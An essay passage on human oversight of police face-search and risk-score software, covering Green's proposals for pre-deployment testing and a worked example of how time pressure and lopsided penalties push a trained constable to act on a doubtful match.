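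The written case would have to cover how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the tool is. Reading a number plate takes little judgement, so a well-tested camera could do most of the reading. Deciding whether to prosecute someone takes a great deal of judgement, and Green would leave that decision to people alone if the tool were untrustworthy. A face search involves both kinds of decision. Software might reasonably suggest a possible match, but the decision to arrest should depend on evidence about the person.

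For any tool that people and software use together, Green wants experiments before deployment, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. After deployment, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff respond to the tool, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. This addresses his own second premise, because the agency could adopt the tool only if reviewers passed the tests, which would give some reason to rely on them.

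Human oversight is harder to test than software. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. A laboratory can run the same photographs through a program twice and get the same scores, but an officer who does well in a classroom may do badly at the end of a night shift.

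Forces could still produce useful evidence for face searches by planting errors, but this would be much harder for risk scores because forces seldom know which scores are wrong. A strict demand for proof might therefore keep most risk scores out of use for years. Supporters of the scores would say that this leaves victims with only officers' unaided judgement, which can also be poor. Green replies that an agency can improve its decisions without an algorithm.

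Tests can measure how many errors investigators catch, but Parliament or an elected council should decide what counts as a pass, because that means deciding how much harm to accept. Suppose operators in Britain wrongly refer an innocent person to investigators in one of every 200 searches. With 300,000 searches a year, investigators would receive 1,500 such referrals. If they caught 70 per cent of them, 450 innocent people a year would remain under suspicion. Whether that is tolerable might depend on whether police invite those people to an interview or put them in a cell.

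### What a trained officer still needs

An officer can pass a realistic test and then fail at work because she lacks the means to use what she learned. For example, a constable who did well on a course with planted errors might receive a face-search result for a shop theft, with a name and a custody photograph. She might think the ears look different but find the still too blurred to be sure.

The officer has nine other files and 40 minutes left on her shift, and her sergeant has already asked why the case is still open. She can't reach the man's employer by phone until the morning, and she has no access to the full video, which might show the thief's tattoo. To drop the match, she would need to write a report and get her sergeant's approval, but she needs neither to act on it.

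She arrests the man. When he turns out to have been at work, the force sees from her record that she completed the training and concludes that she should have known better. The force can blame her more easily because she was trained, even though the training did not help her act on her doubts.

With more time, she could have called the employer, and a force can estimate roughly how much time such checks need. Suppose it makes 25,000 searches a year, a tenth of them produce a lead, and each lead takes two hours of further enquiries. The checks would then take 5,000 hours a year, the work of about three full-time officers. If the force counts only the hours that the software saves, it will not have set aside time for them.

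Her authority to reject the match existed on paper, but she had reasons not to use it. Suppose she expects ten times as much trouble for dropping a correct match as for acting on a wrong one. If *q* is the chance that the match is wrong, then she protects herself by dropping it only when

*q* × 1 > (1 − *q*) × 10

She therefore has to be more than 91 per cent sure that the match is wrong before she has a reason to drop it. A course might help her to estimate *q* more accurately, but she would still have a reason to arrest a man she thought 80 per cent likely to be innocent. If the force reversed the penalties, she would have a reason to drop any match with more than a 9 per cent chance of being wrong, and many thieves would escape.

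A force can avoid both problems by judging officers on whether they made the proper checks, whatever the result. It could also ask for written reasons when officers accept a match as well as when they reject one. Removing the sergeant's approval would be risky because overrides can be harmful, and Green lists supervisor approval among the measures researchers should test. But requiring approval only for overrides makes agreement the easier choice. Allegheny had such a rule for its "mandatory" label, which may help explain why workers still investigated most of the families who received the label by mistake.

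The constable also needed the video, because nothing else could have settled her doubt that evening. Article 26 requires "necessary support" as well as training, which might entitle an officer in an EU country to such help, but the Act does not define "support".

Finally, she needed a better search. The software had accepted a still in which nobody could have compared the ears properly. If the force had set a minimum image quality, the operator could have sent the picture back, and the man's name would never have reached her.
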